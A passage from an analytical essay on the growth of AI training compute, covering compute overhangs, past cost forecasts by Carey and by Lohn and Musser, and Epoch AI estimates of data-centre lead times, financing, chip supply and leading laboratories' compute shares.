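| Ceiling | a month on the largest GPU supercomputer | the largest runs in the rest of AI | the largest complete training runs |
| Overhang ratio at the start | 100,000 | 250–350 | 170 or more |
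| Growth of runs per year | 11.5-fold | about 25-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Growth of ceiling per year | 1.4-fold | 4.2-fold | 4-fold |
| Length from the formula | 5.5 years | 3.1–3.3 years | 0.9 years |

In each case, people had already paid for large computers for another purpose when researchers found a method that improved with more compute. The catch-up phases also became shorter, only partly because the starting gaps were smaller. At post-2012 growth rates, a 170-fold gap would have taken about two and a half years to close. Reinforcement learning could grow much faster because the same companies already had the chips, fast links, software and staff, and mostly had to reassign them. In 2012, researchers still had to learn how to train one network on more than a few chips.

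The later cases can't confirm the explanation of the first because their compute ceilings are too different. Titan belonged to a national laboratory with other work to do, and no AI company could decide to use it. In 2025, xAI could decide how to divide its cluster between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The later cases show that a small new kind of training can quickly grow to the size of a company's existing projects, but not that AI developers in 2012 could have used machines that belonged to somebody else.

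All three cases were also chosen because their training runs did grow. A method whose runs stay small has an overhang ratio too, and the formula gives it a catch-up time once someone assumes a growth rate. Game-playing programs, for example, had plenty of room to grow after 2017, but no known one used more training compute than AlphaGo Zero.

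## When spending and construction time set the pace

In July 2018, two months after OpenAI published its analysis, Carey calculated that training runs growing at the rate OpenAI had found would become unaffordable in 3.5 to 10 years, depending on who paid and how quickly computation became cheaper. Growth slowed long before runs reached his limits. But the largest runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the data centres for them take years to build.

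### Forecasts of a spending limit

Carey started from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and calculated that the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The time until it reaches a limit is then

years = log₁₀(limit / $10 million) × years per tenfold rise

He set the limit for companies at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. That is 2,000 times the starting cost, or 3.3 tenfold increases, which would take 3.7 to 4.6 years. He set the limit for the US government at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Training runs would reach that limit after 4.9 to 6.0 years. The ten-year end of his range also assumes that specialised chips make computation 1,000 times cheaper than the usual trend would, which adds 3.4 to 4.2 years.

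Carey slightly underestimated how fast costs were rising, so his method should show that companies could sustain the trend for only 3.5 to 4.2 years. He treated all his figures as upper bounds, since laboratories might lose interest in larger runs sooner. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware, longer than any company could have paid for it by Carey's numbers.

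*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, estimated that companies could keep up with the compute trend for about two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero's release. It estimated that a project on the trend would cost roughly $700 million in late 2019, and said that growth might already have fallen behind the trend.

Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2018) argued that if compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was less sustainable. Garfinkel compared AI with drug development, where research spending has grown exponentially while the rate of new discoveries has stayed level. He expected AI progress to slow fairly soon unless something major changed, but gave no date.

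In January 2022, Lohn and Musser published a more detailed forecast in a Georgetown policy brief also called *AI and Compute*. They used Google's public price for its TPU chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day at full speed, and extended the 3.4-month trend.

| Date | Cost of a run on the trend | Comparable expense |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $9.4 million | almost six times GPT-3, priced the same way |
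| End of 2021 | over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | the search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | one year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of GDP |
| June 2026 | over $20 trillion | the entire US economy |

Cheaper computation would delay the last date only slightly, to November 2026 if the computation a dollar buys doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

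Lohn and Musser also estimated when the world would run out of chips. They assumed that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year and that each chip lasted three years. If the trend had continued, a single training run would have needed all of these chips for three years, or about 1.6 × 10^30 operations, by the end of 2025. They warned that 35 million was probably far too high, but a tenfold error changes the date by only about a year.

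### Growth slowed before the money ran out

Training runs never reached these limits because compute use had already fallen below the trend. Lohn and Musser noticed this shortfall. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, while their trend line predicted 20,000 for the day OpenAI released it.

Their line also makes the shortfall look small. Extended backward at the same rate, it gives only about 35 petaflop/s-days for October 2017, about a fiftieth of what AlphaGo Zero used, which explains how they could write that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3.

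Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. In spring 2026, the largest known training run was still that of xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 1,700 times GPT-3's compute, or 4.2-fold growth a year between the two models. Grok 4's run was less than half the size of the one Carey expected companies to reach before they ran out of money, and over 3,000 times smaller than a run using every chip in Lohn and Musser's forecast.

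Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, or 2.5% of Carey's $20 billion limit for companies. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, the largest run will pass $20 billion in mid-2028 and $200 billion in 2030. Neither figure may be much of a limit by then, because Carey based his limit on 2017 budgets, and budgets have since grown with the industry. The largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 alone, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

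Lohn and Musser were also concerned about coordinating GPUs. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest language models of 2021, ran on 4,480 GPUs, with each copy of the network spread over 280 of them. Lohn and Musser reported that some experts doubted whether developers could divide such models much further. Three years later, xAI was training on more than 100,000 GPUs.

Garfinkel was right that growth in compute would slow, but progress did not slow with it, at least recently. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

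### A year of waiting for every tenfold increase

In 2025, Epoch AI described how lead time, the time from planning a model to releasing it, constrains a company well before it runs out of money. Larger projects have longer lead times.

| Main constraint | Laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
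| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

A laboratory can rent hundreds or a few thousand GPUs within days, enough for a run of about 10^24 FLOP. For larger runs, companies often buy their own chips. Meta waited six months when it added 10,000 chips to one of its clusters. Clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips usually need new buildings, and the largest need their own power supply. Very large sites consist of several buildings, so a company can use the first ones while it finishes the rest. For this reason, Epoch AI gives a range of one to three years for these sites, although some take longer.

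Chip factories take the longest to build or upgrade. The machines for upgrading an existing factory take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the owner then has to install them and get production running reliably. A new factory takes about three years to build, plus time for planning and permits.

Going from a typical GPU purchase of about $170 million to a $300 billion investment takes a little over three tenfold increases and adds about four years of lead time. Epoch AI rounds this to one extra year per tenfold increase.

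Longer lead times slow growth because investors don't know whether larger models will be profitable. If they spend 1,000 times as much at once and are wrong, they lose the whole investment. Epoch AI therefore expected them to spend ten times as much, wait for the resulting product to earn money, and then decide on the next step. When each step takes a year longer than the last, investors wait longer between decisions. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected one around 2035, which would mean average growth of only about 1.5-fold a year.

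Epoch AI gave several reasons why this could be wrong. Investors might learn to predict profits from tests of a model, without waiting for sales. Builders can also work faster than usual, as when xAI finished Colossus, the data centre where it trained Grok 3, in 122 days. Companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money. A government could pay for a crash programme, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Epoch AI thought the effect might be only half as large as it had estimated, but was confident about its direction.

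The argument also applies to a laboratory's total compute, not directly to its largest training run. Epoch AI wrote that a laboratory could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of its chips.

### Lenders did not wait for the returns

Events since then support the estimates of building time better than the account of how investors behave. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre at 2.1 years, within the range in the table.

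Investors, however, have not waited for each step to pay off. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders then provided or promised nearly $50 billion. About $34.5 billion was for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, and $15.2 billion was for five data centres.

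If Anthropic stops paying its chip loans, the chip company Broadcom covers much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion lacks that protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages, each of which depends on chips arriving rather than on Anthropic's profits.

OpenAI also sped up its spending. Its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, whereas Epoch AI had based its projection on 2.2-fold growth.

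Money still matters. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that investment by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to continue. For now, though, shortages look more pressing than budgets. Axios reported in April that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

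### Training compute and the supply of chips

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

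Performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, spending on chips must be growing about 1.7-fold a year, which is consistent with the 70% annual growth in investment by the large cloud companies.

Epoch AI estimated earlier that the total capacity of installed AI chips, as distinct from new sales, had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the rush of 2023. If sales continue to grow 2.5-fold a year, growth in the installed stock will eventually settle at that rate too. The gap between training runs and chip supply also predates the recent slowdown in sales. According to Epoch AI, the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown only about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

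When training compute grows fivefold a year and chip supply grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of each year's new computing power doubles annually. Longer runs reduce the number of chips needed at once. Training time for frontier models has grown about 1.5-fold a year, so a run that uses five times as much compute needs only about 3.3 times as much computing power at any moment. The share of the world's chips that it occupies then grows about 1.3-fold a year. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, since few developers will wait years for a model.

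The largest training run still uses a small share of the world's AI chips. At 30% utilisation, Grok 4's training would occupy about 190,000 H100s for 100 days, or between 1% and 2% of the AI chips then running worldwide. Even if that share doubled every year, it would take about six years for the largest run to need all the chips.

A single site is a tighter limit. The capacity of the most powerful AI data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same speed. Random errors in the data could put the rate anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1. In November 2026 the most powerful was xAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected no data centre to be much larger until the second half of 2027, when the first of the next group of sites should be finished. Meta's Hyperion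 is due to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

Developers can link several sites, but doing so is difficult. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on OpenAI's language model of that name, quotes the company's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough compute to train the model. OpenAI had to learn to train across several clusters.

Further up the supply chain, the limits differ from part to part. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites an estimate that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Packaging joins a processor to its memory, and the memory supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. The same companies used about 12% of the output of advanced processors, and most of that output went into other products. Factories could therefore switch much of their processor production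 to AI, but making more packaging and memory will require new plants.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless concludes that, if investment continues, chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030. It estimates that production could by then support a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, while growth at current rates would require a run 10,000 times the size. In the near term, large companies can also take a bigger share of existing chips.

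### The compute that leading laboratories do not use

Laboratories still have a lot of room to do that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading laboratories used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models). The last column compares this with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide.

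| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

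The number of chips running worldwide is uncertain because chips take time to install. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If installation takes three months, 16 million were running. A six-month delay would lower that to 12 million and raise the five laboratories' share to about half.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that Google rents out much of its compute to cloud customers, Meta uses many of its GPUs to choose posts and advertisements, and smaller companies run their own models or free ones. A laboratory can outbid the current users of these chips. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's original Colossus data centre and part of Colossus 2. The original site alone gave it about 300,000 H100-equivalents of existing compute.

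There is a new overhang, in the sense of computing capacity that others already own, and AI laboratories are using it up. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's stock and grew fourfold a year while that stock kept tripling, they would have about 80% of it within five years. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that share in under three years.

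After that, the two companies could grow only as fast as chip production. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

### Why GPT-5 was probably a smaller run

Laboratories don't always use their compute for larger training runs. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments instead of final training runs. In 2025, the company divided its total compute about evenly between research and serving users.

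Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods for training reasoning models let a developer match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, OpenAI could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and keep spending on later training at $2 million.

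OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more problems to train on, and competitors were already ahead in programming. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI did as much later training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain the smaller run well. OpenAI had more computing power for each final run than before. A laboratory can therefore build up unused capacity for larger runs even while the industry is short of chips. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to use that capacity for GPT-6.

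The smaller run is also a reason for some caution about the fivefold trend. Companies rarely publish the figures for their best models, and Epoch AI has little data on them after early 2025. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, although the largest runs grew much faster.

### Dating the shift

Between about 2018 and 2023, growth in training compute gradually came to depend on spending and construction time rather than spare capacity. The earliest plausible date for this shift is 2018, when growth seems to have slowed and a month on the largest GPU supercomputer no longer offered much more compute than AlphaGo Zero had used.

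Judging by GPT-3, spending and construction time seem to have begun setting the pace nearer 2020. Epoch AI puts the limit for quick rental at a few thousand chips at most. In 2020, a thousand V100s running for two months at 30% utilisation would have performed about 2 × 10^23 operations, and GPT-3 needed 3 × 10^23. It was therefore close to the largest training run a laboratory could do without arranging for its own cluster.

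By March 2023, the shift was complete for the largest runs. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on a Microsoft cluster of 25,000 GPUs, far more than anyone could rent at short notice. Chip deliveries took months at the time. Construction became the main delay from about 2024, when companies such as xAI began building whole data centres before they could train their next model.
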